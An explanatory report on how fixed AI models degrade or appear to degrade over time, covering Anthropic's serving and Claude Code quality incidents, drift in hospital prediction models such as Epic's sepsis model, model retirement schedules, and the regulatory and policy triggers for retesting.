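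The second fault, which began on August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so an answer in English might suddenly contain Thai or Chinese characters. The third arose when new code for choosing tokens exposed an error in the compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. As a result, the system sometimes discarded the most likely token. Whether the error appeared depended on unrelated details, such as which operations had run just before.

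Jason Clinton said in 2024 that the model file never changes. Even if that is true, the model's answers can get worse, because users receive what the servers compute from that file, and in August 2025 some servers computed it incorrectly. Anthropic also stated that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, which rules out that popular explanation for Claude, though not for other services.

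Anthropic's tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked random.

An outside monitor might have missed the first fault as well. Only 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, so a monitor that sent one request an hour would have had about an 18% chance of reaching one of them on any given day. Even if it had, one odd reply among 24 would hardly have changed the average.

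### Changes to Claude Code, 2026

In spring 2026 the complaints returned, this time mostly from programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes, but none was in the servers that run the model, and the API was unaffected.

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
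| Fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16 to 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort setting to medium because the model's reasoning sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had performed only slightly worse. The company announced the change in the program and let users switch back, but most kept the new default.

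The second change was meant to save money. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once before continuing. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every later step. The model had a record of what it had done but not why, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

The third was a line in the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks without seeing a problem. Anthropic later removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

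A drop of that size is hard to see. To detect a fall from 80% to 77% reliably, a tester who uses a separate sample of questions for each version needs about 2,900 questions per sample. This change would have been even harder for users to identify because Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on the same day, so anyone who switched to the new model got new weights and a new instruction together.

The deleted reasoning and the added instruction changed only the input that Claude Code sent to the model. The weights stayed the same, but the answers got worse because the input was worse. Anyone monitoring the API with fixed prompts would have found nothing wrong and might have concluded that the programmers were imagining the decline.

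Users' own records were more informative. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files with nearly 235,000 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had become quicker to edit code, was less likely to study it first, and reasoned less deeply. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms match closely. Such records can't rule out on their own that the programmers' tasks had changed, but they did show what kind of behavior to look for, in a part of the system that Anthropic's tests hadn't covered.

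Anthropic's staff had mostly missed the problems too. Many used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and an unrelated experiment hid the deletion fault in most sessions. Finding and confirming the cause of that fault took more than a week, even with full access to the code.

### Telling the causes apart

A provider or customer can monitor a service by scoring its answers as they come in and watching for a shift in the scores. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which scores follow one distribution up to an unknown time and another afterwards. It notes that the shift may come from the prompts, the model, the retrieved documents, the tools or the rules on refusals. The scores alone can show when something changed, but not which of these changed.

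Three further tests narrow down the cause. While the service is working well, the tester saves a few hundred real prompts with their answers and all the settings, including any date in the prompt. Later, the tester resends the prompts under the same settings, several times each, at different times of day and on different days of the week.

The tester also needs a control that the provider can't change, such as an open-weight model stored with its software on the tester's own computer. Its scores on the saved prompts should vary only by chance. If they vary more than that, the grading or the tester's equipment has changed.

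Finally, the tester collects fresh requests from the current period and scores both models on them.

| Saved prompts, service | Fresh requests, service | Fresh requests, stored model | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | Steady | New weights, prompt or settings, or a serving fault |
| Steady | Worse | Worse | Harder requests, or right answers that have changed |
| Worse | Worse | Worse | A change in the service and harder requests |
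| Steady | Worse | Steady | Requests that expose a weakness of this model, or a fault that the saved prompts don't trigger |
| Different but no worse | Steady | Steady | A harmless change, such as new hardware |
| Steady | Steady | Steady | Chance, higher expectations, or a fault too rare to show up |

Suppose the service scored 80% on last year's requests and scores 70% on this year's, while the stored model's score fell from 60% to 52%. If harder requests lower both models' scores by about the same amount, they account for roughly eight of the ten points the service lost. That assumption is weakest for questions about recent events, because the two models may have different training cutoffs.

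Test prompts have to reach the model by the same route as users' requests. For the Claude Code problems, saved prompts sent through the API would have given steady results, so the table would have indicated the wrong cause. The tester would have had to replay whole sessions in Claude Code itself and leave some idle for over an hour. Such tests are harder to keep constant, since an app may add the current date or a new instruction to every request.

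Even with a complete set of results, outsiders can't tell new weights from a new system prompt or a serving fault, because each can change the same answers. They can't see how many other users have the same problem, or whether their test requests reach the same servers. They also usually can't measure how other people's habits have changed.

Cryptography could in principle show whether the weights are the same, by letting a provider prove that a particular answer came from a particular model. Chauvin and colleagues describe one such system, but it takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. An alternative that needs less computation also requires the provider's cooperation.

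The provider can run a more direct test if it has kept the old weights and software. It can give the saved prompts to the old weights running in the current system and to the current weights running in the old system. Whichever combination produces the poor answers shows whether the fault is in the current weights or in the current system around them.

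## Long-lived fixed models and the case for testing them again

Modern chatbot models are too new for anyone to have followed one for ten years. Hospitals have used simpler prediction models for longer, often without changing them. Hospitals also find out later which patients became ill or died, so they can check old predictions against those outcomes.

### A sepsis model during the pandemic

In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. The model calculated a risk score from data such as vital signs and laboratory results, using the same weights for every hospital and every year.

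The University of Michigan's hospital switched off the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) attributes the decision to false alarms caused by a change in the patients. This was a case of concept drift, because a fever that had suggested bacterial sepsis now often meant COVID-19.

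Other hospitals saw more alerts too. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared two weeks at each health system, one three weeks before its first COVID-19 case and the other three weeks after. The number of patients fell by 35%, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

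Part of the rise in that share came from hospitals canceling planned operations, which left patients who were sicker on average. The cancellations don't explain why the total number of alerts rose, but many of the new patients were seriously ill, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy. Their figures show that the workload changed within weeks, but the claim that the alerts were false rests on Michigan's account.

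### Failure at a new hospital

The same model had already done badly in Michigan. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a study of almost 40,000 hospital stays there in 2018 and 2019, in which the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases. The article links this result to COVID-19, but the data predate the pandemic. The model was also less than two years old at the time. A more likely explanation is that the model never suited this hospital.

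Such failures are common. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's models did worse in outside studies than in Epic's own tests, and that results varied widely.

The usual measure in these studies is AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random patient who develops the condition higher than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's original model at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so performance varied widely between hospitals even within a short period.

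The second version of Epic's sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust using its own records, scored between 0.82 and 0.92. But the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 out of 100 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases, even without any drift.

Even within one institution, a follow-up can confound the effects of time and place. In *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, Wingert, Williams and colleagues (2026) followed a model from the University of California, Los Angeles, that predicts deaths after surgery. The original, built on patients from 2013 to 2018, had an AUROC of 0.925. The version in use from 2021 to 2023 scored 0.874, but it used only 32 of the original 58 inputs and covered only adult inpatients at the larger of two hospitals. The drop is therefore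 weak evidence about aging.

*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) separates the two effects better. The researchers trained models on records from Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, and tested them at Duke, in North Carolina. They compared each old model with a new one, also trained in Massachusetts, on Duke patients from the same year. Both models came from outside Duke, so the gap between them mostly reflected the old model's age. With one training method, the old model performed 5.7% worse than the new one after two years and 24.8% worse after eight. With another, it performed only 1.8% worse after eight years but, as with the yearbook portraits, the steadiest model wasn't the most accurate. Its worst-case AUROC was the poorest of any method's even when the model was new.

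### How common is decay?

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) paired four common types of model with 32 datasets and found that accuracy declined over time in 91% of the 128 combinations. That percentage is the most quoted figure on aging models.

For each combination, they simulated 20,000 releases. Each time, they picked a random date, trained the model on the preceding year, and tested it on data from a later date. They then calculated the ratio of the later squared error to the squared error at the time of training.

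How much a doubling of the error matters depends on how well the model performed at first. A model that explains 90% of the variation in its target would drop to 80%. A model that starts at 70%, the low end of the range in this study, would drop to 40%.

Some models were accurate for a year and then suddenly got much worse, while another type of model stayed steady on the same data. In other cases, the typical error hardly changed but the worst errors grew. Several models' accuracy also varied with the season, so a test repeated every June could have missed a problem that came back every December.

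The 91% figure has been cited for a broader claim than the evidence supports. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), a paper on monitoring a hospital AI tool, cites it to support the statement that over 90% of AI models can get worse with time. But 26 of the 32 datasets concern flight delays or share prices, and all the models were small. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns that the figure doesn't estimate how many pathology tools will degrade, and calls decline a risk rather than an inevitability. The figure also measures how often accuracy declined, not whether the decline was large enough to matter.

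Vela and colleagues' explanation is also overstated. They avoided datasets with abrupt changes and concluded that aging is a separate phenomenon that drift in the data can't fully explain. But on a large enough sample, a fixed model's average error can change only if the inputs or their correct outputs change. A steady average flight delay doesn't rule out such a change, since the causes of delays may have changed. Their results are better evidence that some models are much more sensitive than others to the same gradual change.

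Models that use medical records can also decline severely. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) built imitations of commercial sepsis models and tested them on dated hospital records. Over a decade, the AUROC of one imitation, a neural network that used the same kinds of input as Epic's model, fell from 0.729 to 0.525, little better than guessing. This network was not Epic's actual product, and only some of the imitations declined.

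### Good rankings with wrong probabilities

Several recent follow-up studies found that old models still ranked people well but gave the wrong probabilities. Suppose a model gives 100 emergency patients an average 30% chance of admission, and the hospital prepares 30 beds. If only 24 patients need a bed, six stay empty, even if the model ranked every patient correctly. AUROC measures only the ranking, so it would not reveal the problem.

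Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, found this pattern at a hospital near Perth, Australia. They trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017, froze it, and tested it on every quarter from 2018 to 2023. Its average AUROC was 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 it had scored on the original data. But its forecast of beds needed, almost exactly right at first, was off by an average of 7.4 beds a day. A hospital that checked only AUROC would have missed this error.

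The worst quarter was the first of 2022, when Western Australia had its first major wave of COVID-19. Retraining the model every three or six months cut the average error to between 4 and 4.5 beds, and the shorter interval gave no measurable advantage. Even with retraining, the bed forecasts got worse over the six years.

In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) froze a score built on a 2015 survey of American high-school students and applied it to four later surveys. The AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overestimated the average risk in three of the four. The later surveys also differed in other ways. For example, the 2023 survey used tablets instead of paper, and its response rate was 35%, down from 60% in 2015.

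The simplest repair was often the best. With 1,000 new answers, the researchers could usually correct the probabilities by adjusting a single number that raises or lowers everyone's predicted risk together. Re-estimating the whole model from only 250 answers made its rankings worse. Drift is therefore not always a reason to retrain a model.

This works only if the relative importance of the inputs still holds. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examined intensive-care records from 2010 to 2020 in Silesia, Poland, and found that the link with death had changed significantly for 15 of 37 risk factors, after adjustment for other factors. A model that combined such factors still ranked later patients well by risk, because some of the changes offset each other. Its main error was overestimating the overall risk of death.

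Some models barely drift. Ma and colleagues describe a study by Simon and colleagues that tested suicide-risk models on about 13.1 million later medical visits. The models' rankings and probabilities stayed stable, and rebuilding the models every year brought no consistent benefit.

### How far this applies to language models

Among language models, the closest match to a hospital's risk score is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as a filter for harmful requests. It has a fixed set of possible outputs, and someone can check a sample of its decisions. If misuse became rarer, a provider could correct the filter's threshold much as a hospital corrects a risk score.

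A general-purpose chatbot's answers are harder to check against outcomes. A hospital can usually find out whether a patient developed sepsis, but a chatbot's provider may never learn how the chatbot's advice turned out. Adjusting a single number also would not correct an outdated answer about Venezuela's president or a habit of giving in to persistent users.

Language models also have an advantage, because people can give them new information in a news report or an instruction, although the models may fail to use it or misinterpret it. The staff in Michigan could give Epic's model information about the pandemic only through the inputs it already had. These medical studies measure the accuracy of predictions, so they provide almost no evidence about whether an old language model will still refuse harmful requests or follow its instructions.

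### How long language models stay in use

Retirement schedules show how long a provider keeps an old version available, but not how many people use it. In the table, that period starts on the date in each version's name, which is close to its release date. The retirement dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's list of shutdowns and, for one model, Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)*.

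| Version | Date in its name | Retirement | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 18, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 30 months |
| GPT-4o, August version | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 29 months |
| Claude 3 Haiku, from Google | March 7, 2024 | August 23, 2026 | 29 months |
| Claude 3 Haiku, from Anthropic | March 7, 2024 | April 20, 2026 | 25 months |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
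| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months |

A model can disappear from a company's app long before businesses lose access to it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, having restored it once before after users complained (OpenAI, 2026). Existing software could keep using the model through the API for almost another year. OpenAI may also sell some customers dedicated capacity after a model's official shutdown.

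Microsoft says its cloud service closes each model to new customers 12 months after launch and schedules it for retirement at 18 months. Its service for US government customers has a separate schedule.

Nobody can retire every copy of an open-weight model. Anyone who downloaded one in 2026 can still run it in 2036, whatever its developer advises. Installations with no internet connection, such as some factory or military networks, may have more reason to keep an old model, because someone has to carry in and approve new files for every update. They also can't search the web, so they depend more on what the model learned in training. There is no public count of such installations.

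Some organizations, including hospitals, replace software slowly. Epic released its improved sepsis model in 2022, but more than 100 health-care organizations still used the 2018 version in August 2025, according to figures from Epic in Wong and colleagues' study.

### The case for testing again, and the objections

An organization tests a model to decide whether to use it, but the decision usually stands long after the test. If the users, facts or tasks change, the organization is relying on evidence about conditions that no longer exist. Tests on dated data show that scores tend to predict performance less well as they age. The decline can be too slow to notice day to day, and a good overall score can hide it, as happened with the bed forecasts in Perth.

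Retesting is often unnecessary for customers who upgrade quickly, because companies replace the leading models within months and the next model's tests arrive before the old results are out of date. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available for 14 months after its release, long enough for two retests at five-month intervals, and GPT-4o will have lasted more than twice as long. Customers who stay on an old model also learn little about it from a new model's results.

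The labor that testing requires is a more serious problem. A small automated test can take little effort to run, but somebody has to know the right answers. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* describes the time and expertise needed to check a radiology tool's results by hand as prohibitive, and reports that radiologists often resist doing it during their normal work. It proposes having language models on the hospital's own computers do the checking. This saves labor, but the hospital then has to verify those models too.

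An organization can limit costs by retesting most often where mistakes do the most harm. A model that drafts birthday messages may not need retesting. Ma and colleagues' results also suggest that a retest needn't lead to an expensive rebuild.

The strongest objection to retesting is that repeating an old test misses new conditions. A fixed model can score as well as before on last year's questions even if users now ask completely different ones. A reassessment also needs recent requests, up-to-date reference answers, and simulations of conditions that may soon become common. It should cover current laws and software, and any tools or permissions the model has gained.

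Even repeating an old test can be hard. OpenAI planned to shut down its service for storing and running tests on November 30, 2026, so customers who kept their tests there had to move them. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the newest version of its API in October 2026, so repeating a test at its original temperature requires an older version of the API as well as the old model. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models stops researchers from comparing models over time, and says it hopes to make past models public again one day.

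### Fixed intervals and sudden events

In a hypothetical example, a company finds that a model's test score becomes misleading by 0.2 percentage points a month. It can tolerate an error of 1 point. The longest safe interval is the tolerable error divided by the monthly change:

1 / 0.2 = 5 months

The company should therefore retest every five months, assuming each new score is exactly right. If a new score could be off by half a point, only the other half point is left for drift, and the interval shrinks to 2.5 months.

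Precise tests also need many questions. If the model succeeds about 80% of the time, reliably detecting a drop of 1 percentage point between two separate sets of questions takes about 25,000 questions in each set. Many companies could not afford that and would have to accept a larger margin of error, or watch for particular failures instead of a small change in the average.

The schedule fails if the world changes suddenly. Suppose a new law makes many of the model's answers wrong one month after a test, so the old score is now 6 points too high. The next test is four months away. If such events happen at random times, the average wait for the next test is half the five-month interval, or 2.5 months. Cutting that to one week would require a full test every two weeks. The Michigan hospital couldn't have waited five months, but it didn't need to because its nurses complained.

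The alternative is to retest when something relevant happens. Finlayson and colleagues list events that should prompt a check of a medical model, including new scanners, a change in diagnostic codes, a merger that brings in rural patients, a new treatment and a new disease. They also list financial incentives, since recorded diagnoses of sepsis rose when hospitals were paid differently for sepsis than for other causes of death. For a language model, a similar list might include a new group of users, new permissions, a major software release, or a widely shared way around its refusals.

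This works only if somebody notices the event and recognizes that it matters. Clalit, an Israeli health-care provider, trained a model on data from 2018 and 2019 to predict which patients will need hospital care. Its monitoring later detected a shift in recorded values of LDH, a substance measured in blood tests, according to *A global log for medical AI* (2025). The shift, which a list of dramatic events would probably not have included, mattered little for this model but could have changed the risk scores if the model had relied more on LDH.

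Automatic checks can detect changes in a model's inputs with little effort, but they can miss concept drift, where the correct answer to the same input changes. It is therefore sensible to combine monitoring with a list of events that require an immediate retest, and to retest at a fixed interval as a backstop. The interval should depend on how fast the subject changes. A model used for mathematics probably needs testing less often than one used for tax advice, which also needs a retest whenever the law changes.

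### What the rules require

Most legal duties to reassess a model apply after a change to the model, after a harmful incident or on a scheduled date. The table shows whether a change in the world can also require reassessment when the model stays the same.

| Rules | What leads to a new assessment | Is a change in the world enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A substantial modification of the system | Not for a new formal assessment, but providers must monitor performance |
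| EU code of practice, models with systemic risk | Changes in the model or its use, serious incidents, or doubts about earlier tests | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model | Not by itself |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's law | Not by itself |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent audit every year from 2028 | The audit happens anyway, but may not retest old models |
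| US rules for AI medical devices | A significant change to the device or its intended use | Usually not, unless it leads to a reportable problem |

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must collect and analyze data on how the system performs throughout its life. If the system no longer meets the Act's requirements, the provider must correct it. This applies even when a change in the world caused the problem, but the provider has to detect the problem first.

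The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to a direct duty. It requires signatories that make the most capable general-purpose models to update a model's safety report if they have good reason to think the report's conclusions no longer hold. The code gives examples that can apply even to a frozen model, including a material change in how people use it and developments that undermine the external validity of earlier tests, meaning how well their results apply outside the test.

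Under the same code, companies must normally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, but they can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed. A company could therefore treat a model's fixed weights as a reason not to check for changes, and so miss the evidence that would require an update.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year, but the review doesn't have to include new tests of an old model. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same approach but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Neither law expressly requires a developer to retest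 an unchanged model just because its users or the news have changed.

Illinois's audits will at least follow a schedule that doesn't depend on new releases. But they examine the developer, so an auditor could confirm that a company followed its own framework even if that framework never calls for retesting older models.

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA can approve a plan for certain AI updates in advance. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, but a slow loss of accuracy may not cause a clear incident. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift.

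AI laboratories' policies have set different triggers for testing models again. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for new tests after a sixfold increase in effective computing power or three months of fine-tuning progress, neither of which applies to a model that nobody is developing further. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also covered significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as new features. This would cover new permissions for a fixed model, but not changes in how people use it.

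Anthropic's October 2024 policy came closer to accounting for changes outside the model. It called for a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. The same weights can become more dangerous when people discover better ways to use them. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced risk reports every three to six months, which can bring an unchanged model up for review.

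Guidance for hospitals is similarly vague. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* found that reviews widely recommend monitoring after release but don't specify how often to check or what result should lead to action. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance. For the sepsis model, a hospital might have decided to investigate if the share of patients with alerts rose by 50%, and to pause the alerts if the share doubled and a quick check found mostly false alarms. Across the 24 hospitals, the increase passed 50% two weeks after the first COVID-19 case and 100% a week later.
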